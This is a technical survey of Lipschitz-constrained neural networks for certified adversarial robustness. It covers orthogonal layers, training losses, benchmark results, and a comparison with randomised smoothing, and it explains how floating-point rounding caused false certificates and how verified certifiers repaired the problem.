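A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network made of layers with constant 1 has a constant of at most 1 at any depth. In the Euclidean norm, the constant of a linear layer $x\mapsto Wx+b$ is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Most common activations, including ReLU, have constant 1.

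The product of the layer constants can greatly overstate the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is $2\times2=4$. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 but the product is about a million, which would make every certified radius about a million times too small.

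Orthogonal matrices avoid this. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W=I$, where $W^\top$ is $W$ with rows and columns exchanged and $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing. It preserves the length of every vector, because

$$\|Wx\|^2=x^\top W^\top W x=x^\top x=\|x\|^2.$$

All its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for the linear layers the product bound is exact.

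Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value would also give every layer a constant of 1. But *LipSSD* (2026), which builds object detectors with bounded constants, points out that the smaller singular values would then weaken the gradients. If 20 layers each halve the differences between images along a certain direction, together they shrink those differences about a millionfold. The differences then barely affect the scores, and training receives almost no signal about that direction.

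### Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which discourage this with a penalty:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\beta$ sets the strength. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with a suitable step size, is the same as one step of a known algorithm for making matrices orthogonal. It replaces each singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

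In real training, the classification loss also pulls the matrix away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few correcting steps after each update, so the singular values end up near 1 but not exactly 1. If 50 layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, the network's constant can be as high as $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$, and a radius computed with $L=1$ could be 64% too large. The penalty makes small constants likely, but a valid certificate requires a sound upper bound on the singular values of the trained network's weight matrices.

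Reparametrisation can instead enforce orthogonality exactly. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $\theta$, and the program first computes $A=\theta-\theta^\top$. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$. The Cayley transform then gives the layer's actual weights:

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

To check that $W$ is orthogonal, note that exchanging rows and columns turns $A$ into $-A$, so $W^\top=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$. The matrices $I+A$ and $I-A$ can be multiplied in either order, so everything in $W^\top W$ cancels and leaves $I$. For example,

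$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}7&1\\1.5&-2\end{pmatrix}\ \Rightarrow\ A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\ \Rightarrow\ W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, as orthogonality requires. Any other $\theta$ would also give an orthogonal matrix.

The matrix exponential $\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\cdots$ also turns a skew-symmetric $A$ into an orthogonal matrix, since $\exp(A)^\top\exp(A)=\exp(-A)\exp(A)=I$. Neither the exponential nor the Cayley transform can produce every orthogonal matrix. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that the Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix that exactly reverses any direction.

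Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Making the filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, so methods for building orthogonal convolutions often convert the image into spatial frequencies, apply an orthogonal matrix at each frequency and convert back, which adds computation.

Some implementations also replace the exact formula with an approximation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses two earlier designs that do this. One cuts off the exponential series after a few terms, and earlier work found that its layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. The other uses an iterative method that can lose orthogonality even with 64-bit numbers.

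The network BRONet uses $W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. If $V$ is a single column, $W$ reflects vectors across the plane perpendicular to that column, which preserves their length. The formula needs no iteration, and $V$ can be much narrower than $W$, which saves time and memory.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies the constraint in the training step. Each matrix $X$ starts out orthogonal. The training step removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink $X$, uses the rest to form a small skew-symmetric matrix $A$, and replaces $X$ with $X\exp(A)$. Since $X$ and $\exp(A)$ are both orthogonal, their product is too.

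Computing the exponential exactly at every step would be slow, so LipNeXt uses only $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ when $A$ is very small and adds more terms when $A$ is larger. The three-term series always stretches vectors slightly. In two dimensions, it lengthens them by about two parts in ten million at the largest $A$ for which LipNeXt uses it, which would add up to about 0.2% over 10,000 steps. To correct this, LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each full pass through the training data.

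LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. (The theorem assumes that pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.) Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

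### Activations that preserve length

ReLU discards information about negative inputs, and a network with constrained layers cannot compensate. For example, the function $|x|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and an ordinary ReLU network computes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The hidden weights $(1,-1)$ and the output weights $(1,1)$ both have length $\sqrt2$. Scaling both vectors to length 1 gives $|x|/2$.

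No other choice of weights works. To keep a slope of size 1, every layer must pass on the full gradient. ReLU does this only where the neurons that matter are on, and a network whose relevant neurons are always on is linear. As Brau and colleagues report, Anil, Lucas and Grosse identified this limit in 2019 and proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves length. With groups of two, the network can compute $|x|$ in three steps:

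$$x\ \to\ \left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2},\,-\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2}\right)\ \to\ \left(\tfrac{|x|}{\sqrt2},\,-\tfrac{|x|}{\sqrt2}\right)\ \to\ \tfrac{|x|}{2}+\tfrac{|x|}{2}=|x|.$$

The weights are $(1/\sqrt2,-1/\sqrt2)$ in both linear layers, and they have length 1.

Another solution keeps ReLU and adds a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. One such layer computes $x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b)$ and has Lipschitz constant 1 for every $\theta$ and $b$. With a single input, $\theta=1$ and $b=0$, it gives $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, which the next layer can negate to get $|x|$. LipNeXt uses a simpler activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

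Anil and colleagues proved, for the $L_\infty$ norm, that constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues caution that this result does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks can approximate any such function on a bounded region. Both theorems cover functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no corresponding theorem for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with ten classes.

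A function with a bounded Lipschitz constant can, in principle, produce any boundary between two classes. The distance from an image to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, has Lipschitz constant 1 whatever the boundary's shape, and it gives the largest possible certificate. The difficulty is finding a good function from limited data.

### Training for large margins

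A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still be useless, because the architecture doesn't prevent its margins from being tiny. Its certified radii would then be correct but close to zero, so the loss must reward large margins.

The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. A common modification subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before the conversion. For a target radius $\varepsilon$, a typical offset is $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, which is about 0.2 for $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=36/255$. If the correct class scores 2.1 and the runner-up scores 2.0, the classifier is right, but the modified loss uses 1.9 and 2.0, so training continues to widen the gap.

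Multiplying all the scores by ten does not increase the certified radius, since it multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) use this fact to explain how the choice of $L$ affects training. A network with a low $L$ cannot produce large scores, so its confidence is low even on easy images, and minimizing cross-entropy continues to favor larger margins. This makes the network more robust but less accurate. With a high $L$, the loss becomes small sooner, and the network fits fine detail but has smaller radii.

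Their method sets $L$ automatically. After each pass through the training data, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images. It lowers $L$ if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident.

However, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant cannot have large margins on every image at once. Lai and colleagues prove a lower bound on a loss that measures margins, and this bound rises as the Lipschitz constant falls. They conclude that a network should not use its limited capacity to enlarge margins that are already large, so their loss gives images with large margins less weight. On CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with their loss, 0.275 with cross-entropy plus a direct reward for margin, and 0.258 with plain cross-entropy.

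### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Chiron and colleagues explain that it can't exceed the true robust accuracy, which can't exceed the accuracy measured under any particular attack. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with every radius measured in the Euclidean norm.

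| Network | Generated training images | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | None | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026), 256 million parameters | None | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 4 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
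| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

A network can also trade accuracy for larger radii. Without generated images, a 2022 design reached 49.0% at a radius of 108/255, higher than LipNeXt, but it labelled only 71.6% of unchanged images correctly.

ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. At Euclidean radius 36/255, BRONet certified 37.6% of test images, and LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 41.2%. At radius 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% and labelled 41.0% of unchanged images correctly. The best earlier network of this kind in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 14.2% at that radius.

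Adding parameters to LipNeXt improved its certified accuracy, and widening the network helped more than deepening it. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it four times as deep, from 32 to 128 layers, raised that accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to produce new pictures resembling their training data. Four million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 percentage points at Euclidean radius 36/255, and two million added 3.1 points on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues found that without generated images, making LipNeXt even larger improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, a form of overfitting.

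Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%. Adding four million generated images to the original 50,000 enlarged BRONet's training set about 81-fold, or a little over six doublings, but certified accuracy rose by only about 1.2 points per doubling. Generated images probably help less than new photographs because the generator was trained on existing photographs, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

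The margin theorem holds wherever the training images come from, so a certificate is valid even if the training data are poor. Better data can enlarge the certified radii.

### Randomised smoothing

The main rival method for Euclidean certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), is randomised smoothing. It works with any classifier. The program adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has probability $p>0.5$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the vote's outcome cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

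$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

The guarantee is also a Lipschitz bound. Averaging over noise smooths the classifier's output, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. This holds for any original classifier because the bound depends only on the noise.

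Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about $3.2\sigma$. Larger radii require more noise, which hides detail in the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 in which a classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ was right on 86.6% of unchanged images but certified none at Euclidean radius 1. With $\sigma=1$, it certified 19.3% at that radius, but its accuracy on unchanged images fell to 48.0%.

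Sun and colleagues therefore let a second smoothed classifier choose $\sigma$ for each image. They prove that the certificate remains valid if the choice is the same throughout the certified region, and have formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Either vote can be wrong, so their error probabilities add.

Smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz networks at large radii. Sun and colleagues report that an existing smoothing method, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying, certified 52.4% of ImageNet images at Euclidean radius 1 with $\sigma=0.5$. LipNeXt certified 22.4% at the same radius. On CIFAR-10, the same smoothing method with $\sigma=0.25$ certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certified at most 55.8% at a smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). The smoothing figures may be less precise because, according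 to Hu and colleagues, certification takes so much computation that most such tests have used 1,000 images or fewer.

The main argument for Lipschitz networks is the computing time that randomized smoothing needs. In Sun and colleagues' tests, smoothing took about 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 samples each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

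The difference in speed matters most when a system must respond in real time. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel in a street scene. They computed certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing.

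Their certificate limits how many pixels an attacker can switch to a wrong class at once. Each correctly labelled pixel has its own certified radius, and an attacker can switch several pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than the square of the total change. If every radius is 0.1, a change of Euclidean size 1 can switch at most 100 of the million or so pixels.

Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing certificates can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. Lowering that probability to one in a billion, with the same 10,000 samples, would reduce the maximum radius only from about $3.2\sigma$ to $2.9\sigma$. The larger obstacle is that the system must run thousands of evaluations for each image.

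### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known defence that provides no certificate. For each training image, an attack program searches for a nearby image with a high loss, and the network trains on that image. The search may miss the worst case, so the method does not guarantee robustness. Researchers measure robustness by attacking the trained network, and a stronger attack can lower the measured value.

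Brau and colleagues report that the best such result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images. They don't state the norm or radius for this figure, so it cannot be compared with the certified results above. The norm makes a large difference. For example, an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8 levels, which can produce a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about 12 times the usual Euclidean radius of 36/255.

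Accuracy under attack also improves slowly with more computation. The 74% result took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The researchers predict that accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations.

### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a truck as a car with scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the wrong prediction still has a certified radius of 0.495. Certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions, so researchers need labels for the test images to calculate it. New images in use have no labels, and the figure is a good guide to performance on them only if they resemble the test set. Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

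People want a classifier to give the same answer for images that look the same, but Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Making every value in a CIFAR-10 image one level brighter is invisible, but it moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{3072}/255\approx0.22$, so a certificate at the usual radius of $36/255\approx0.14$ does not cover the change.

Larger radii do not solve the problem. For example, suppose an image shows a square black letter C on a white background, 20 pixels tall, with strokes 3 pixels thick and a gap of 3 by 3 pixels in its right side. Filling the gap turns the C into an O and changes 9 pixels in three colour channels from white to black, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$. Moving the C one pixel to the right leaves it a C but changes 62 pixels, a distance of $\sqrt{186}\approx13.6$. A classifier that tells the two letters apart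 must have a certified radius below 5.2 around the original C, so no Euclidean certificate can cover the one-pixel shift.

The certificate can also be derived for other distances. Brau and colleagues cite one for text, where the distance is the number of edits. For images, engineers would need a distance that is small for the shifted C and large for the O, and layers whose amplification of that distance they can limit.

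## How rounding errors produced false robustness certificates

The margin certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation. Rounding changes the network's outputs and also the certifier's results, because the certifier is itself a numerical program. Either error can produce a false certificate, in which a prediction certified as stable within some radius changes at a point inside that radius when the network runs. The theorem remains true, but the system doesn't meet its assumption of exact arithmetic.

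### What rounding does to a network

Most of the networks in this section run in float32, a format that stores 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal ones) and an exponent. The gap between neighbouring float32 numbers grows as the numbers get larger, from about 0.00000006 just below 1 to 0.0625 near one million. A program that adds 0.3 to a million and then subtracts the million gets 0.3125, which is about 4% too high.

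The order of operations also affects the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, this equals 0 when evaluated from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. When processors add many numbers in parallel, the order can depend on the software library or the number of inputs processed at once, so the same stored weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

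Some proofs still hold under rounding, such as the proof that the aircraft network's weighted sums are monotone, but a Lipschitz bound can fail. For example, a program that adds a million to its input and then subtracts a million returns its input in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, the inputs 0.03124 and 0.03126 give 0 and 0.0625, so the output moves about 3,000 times as far as the input. Two inputs closer to the rounding threshold, one on each side, would give a larger ratio. A certifier therefore can't account for rounding by using a somewhat larger constant.

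Researchers first demonstrated the problem on verifiers that analyse a trained network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that disprove a verifier's robustness claims. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that rounding in the certifier's arithmetic can make a certified radius too large, even for linear models, where the exact radius has a simple formula. It proposes using interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit throughout the computation, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

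### A certifier that computed a Lipschitz constant of zero

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published a method for training "globally robust" networks and a certifier for them. For each pair of a predicted class $i$ and a rival class $j$, the certifier uses a separate constant $L_{ij}$ that bounds how fast the gap between their scores can change. It accepts a radius $\varepsilon$ if the gap exceeds $L_{ij}\,\varepsilon$ for every rival.

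Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that this certifier could compute constants of zero. Their example is a toy network with one input and two weights of about $\pm1.2\times10^{-38}$, whose true constant is at most about $2.4\times10^{-38}$. The certifier computed zero, probably because it squared the weights to find a length, and the squares, roughly $10^{-76}$, round to zero in float32. It then certified every output at every radius.

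Nobody would deploy that network, but Tobler and colleagues also found two ordinary programming errors, one of which affected a realistic model. The program added $10^{-9}$ to a length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero, and this made the constant too small when the length was tiny. Tobler and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark, and rescaled two of its layers, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

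The other error occurred when all classes had equal scores. The certifier then accepted any radius, although the smallest change to the input can alter the prediction in a tie. Tobler and colleagues could find inputs that triggered this error for all three image classifiers they studied.

### Why power iteration is unsafe and Gram iteration is safe

Even without these errors, the certifier's method for computing Lipschitz constants was unsound. A layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix $M$, which programs can only approximate. Leino and colleagues used power iteration, which starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces it with $M^\top Mv$, and returns the stretching factor $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$. As the vector turns towards the direction that $M$ stretches most, the factor approaches the largest singular value but never exceeds it, because that value is the greatest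 possible stretch.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which approaches the largest singular value of a matrix $M$ from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never less than the largest one. Replacing $M$ with $M^\top M$ squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. After $n$ replacements, the program takes the Frobenius norm and then $n$ square roots to undo the squaring.

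For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the largest singular value is 2. Power iteration from the vector $(1,1)$ produces $(4,1)$, then $(16,1)$, then $(64,1)$. Gram iteration produces diagonal matrices with entries 4 and 1, then 16 and 1, then 256 and 1.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5811 | 2.2361 |
| 1 | 1.9554 | 2.0305 |
| 2 | 1.9971 | 2.0010 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

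The certified radius is the score gap divided by the constant, so an estimate of 1.5811 makes the radius 26% too large. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radius too small. Power iteration fails completely if it starts from the vector $(0,1)$, returning 1 at every step because $M$ never turns that vector towards the first coordinate. A random start makes this very unlikely, but a proof has to rule it out.

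### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the program meets its specification. The program represents real numbers as exact fractions, so its arithmetic does not round. When it shortens numbers to keep them manageable, it computes a limit on the resulting error and adds that limit to the bound. Fractions can't express every square root exactly, so the program uses a method of successive averages that approaches the root from above.

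The verified program certified almost as many images as the unverified one. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at Euclidean radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, it certified 46.12%, 0.30 percentage points less than the unverified program. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the constants in exact fractions, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though this is done only once per network. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds.

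This removed rounding from the certifier but not from the network. The Dafny specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, and Tobler and colleagues call this gap a key problem for future work.

### False certificates from the verified certifier

Most certified radii are smaller than they could be, and this slack might have absorbed the network's rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on the three image classifiers from the 2025 work.

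The first search looked for any false certificate. It moved from a test image to the boundary between two classes, then searched for pairs of points increasingly close to the boundary, one on each side. For each classifier, Murray collected 30 pairs in which the verified certifier accepted the first point at a radius that included the second, even though the float32 network classified them differently. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice.

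The second search used unmodified test images and the usual radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Each colour value in the altered images also had to be one of the 256 standard levels. The search found no false certificates for the normally trained classifiers, though it can miss some.

Murray then gave the classifiers very large biases that cancelled each other in exact arithmetic, like adding and subtracting a million. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the change made little difference to the certifier, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%)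 for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10, though the true numbers of false certificates may be higher for all three datasets.

A team that trains its own float32 classifier is therefore unlikely to encounter this problem at ordinary radii. Someone who certifies a downloaded classifier is less protected, because the supplier could have chosen weights that exploit rounding. Neither good test accuracy nor a verified real-arithmetic certifier would reveal this.

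### Bounding the rounding error separately

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate limit on how far the executed network can stray from it. Let $m$ be the ideal gap between the predicted class and a rival, $\hat m$ the gap that the machine produces, and $L$ the constant for that pair. Let $E_0$ be a limit on the difference between the two gaps at the original image $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ a limit that holds at every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. For any such point $x'$,

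$$\hat m(x')\ \ge\ m(x')-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat m(x)-E_0-L\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon.$$

The first step moves from the executed network to the ideal one, the second uses the Lipschitz constant, and the third moves back to the executed network. If the last expression is positive for every rival class, the executed network gives the same answer throughout the radius. Suppose the executed network's gap is 0.7 and $L\varepsilon=0.5$. The prediction passes this test if each error limit is 0.05 but fails if each is 0.15.

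The error limits come from following rounding errors through the layers. If $D_\ell$ limits the error after layer $\ell$, then

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell,\qquad D_0=0.$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is an upper bound on how much the layer amplifies the errors it receives, and in float32 it is close to the layer's largest singular value. The term $\beta_\ell$ accounts for the new errors the layer introduces, which grow with the number of products in each sum and the size of the numbers. In float32, a sum of $n$ products can be off by about $n\times2^{-24}$ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.02%. The program also checks that no number in the network can become too large for the format, because the error formulas would then fail.

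These limits assume the worst case at every layer, so Murray offers a tighter version for use before deployment. This version also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, measures the difference between the two runs and the actual size of the intermediate values, and adds a small allowance for the 64-bit run's own errors. The result is still a proof because the allowance and the Lipschitz constants extend the measurements to the whole region around the image.

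Murray also moved the slow part of Gram iteration from exact fractions to 64-bit arithmetic, with a proved limit on its rounding error. Computing the constants for the CIFAR-10 network now takes 19.5 seconds.

### What the repair costs

The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found. It certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with inflated biases. The table gives certified robust accuracy for float32 networks at the stated Euclidean radii. HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 28 measurements per event, and the two EMNIST tasks involve classifying handwritten characters into 62 and 47 classes.

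| Task | Radius | Rounding in the network ignored | Worst-case limits | Limits with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

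CIFAR-10 loses by far the most because its input vectors are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the allowance for real changes to the image grows with the radius. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

Wider networks lose more certified inputs, however. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points under the worst-case limits. With the 64-bit measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points. All of these networks are far smaller than the billion-parameter LipNeXt, so the loss at that scale is unknown.

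Murray compared the method with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich that follows a range of possible values through each layer and can account for the network's rounding. ERAN's float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five image tasks. Murray therefore also built a more lenient version, which accounts for only part of the rounding and so isn't sound for float32.

| Task | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, lenient float32 | ERAN, own float32 setting | Murray, with measurements |
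|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 70.06% |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN's more detailed analysis does better than Murray's when it ignores rounding, but it loses more than nine-tenths of its certificates when it accounts for rounding. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances build up through the analysis, whereas Murray's method subtracts one total from the final gap. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while the lenient ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

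The comparison favours each tool in some respects. ERAN measures changes in the $L_\infty$ norm, so Murray gave it a smaller region that fits inside the Euclidean one, which is easier to certify. But all five networks were trained with Leino and colleagues' method, which rewards the kind of Lipschitz bound that Murray's certifier uses.

### What remains to be trusted

Machine-checked proofs still start from axioms. Tobler and colleagues assume the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts behind Gram iteration. Murray's proofs, written in the proof checker Rocq, assume that the largest singular value exists and has nine textbook properties. They also rely on six axioms from Rocq's library. An error in any of these assumptions is unlikely.

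Murray's program is a larger risk. Tobler and colleagues proved their code correct, but Murray proved only the mathematics and implemented it in about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The part that ignores rounding in the network exactly reproduced the verified certifier's results on three networks. The correctness of the new part, which handles the rounding, depends on careful review. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to write both the proofs and the Python. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step and a person needs to review only the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. The Python has no such check, so a mistake like the one about ties could go unnoticed.

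The certificate also assumes that the machine rounds each operation to the nearest available number and handles very small numbers in the standard way. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces very small float32 numbers with zero. The experiments therefore used a simpler program that Murray had tested against the assumptions. A proof on paper extends the method to machines that treat very small numbers as TensorFlow does, with almost no effect on the limits, but Rocq has not checked it. The theory does not cover specialised chips that merge several operations into one.

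Szász and colleagues built networks that were 98.11% accurate in one numerical precision and 0.11% accurate in another. None of the verifiers they tested detected the difference, because each analysed either the ideal network or a single way of executing it. They recommend deterministic hardware and software, with a verifier that follows the same operations in the same order. Murray's error limits hold for any order of addition, but only for the number format that the engineer specifies.

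### Lower precision and 8-bit networks

Many deployed networks use fewer than 32 bits to save memory and time. In float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, Murray's search found false certificates for normally trained networks at radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in float32. The error limits also become too large to be useful. For a sum over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is about $3{,}072\times2^{-11}=1.5$ times the products' combined size. Neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN certified any float16 inputs. Many chips multiply in 16 bits but add in 32, and Murray expects that modelling this would make useful certificates possible.

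Low precision can also affect the constraint during training. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in low precision, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Engineers could check the constant after training by running Gram iteration on the stored matrices, but they would still need a bound on the rounding error when the network runs.

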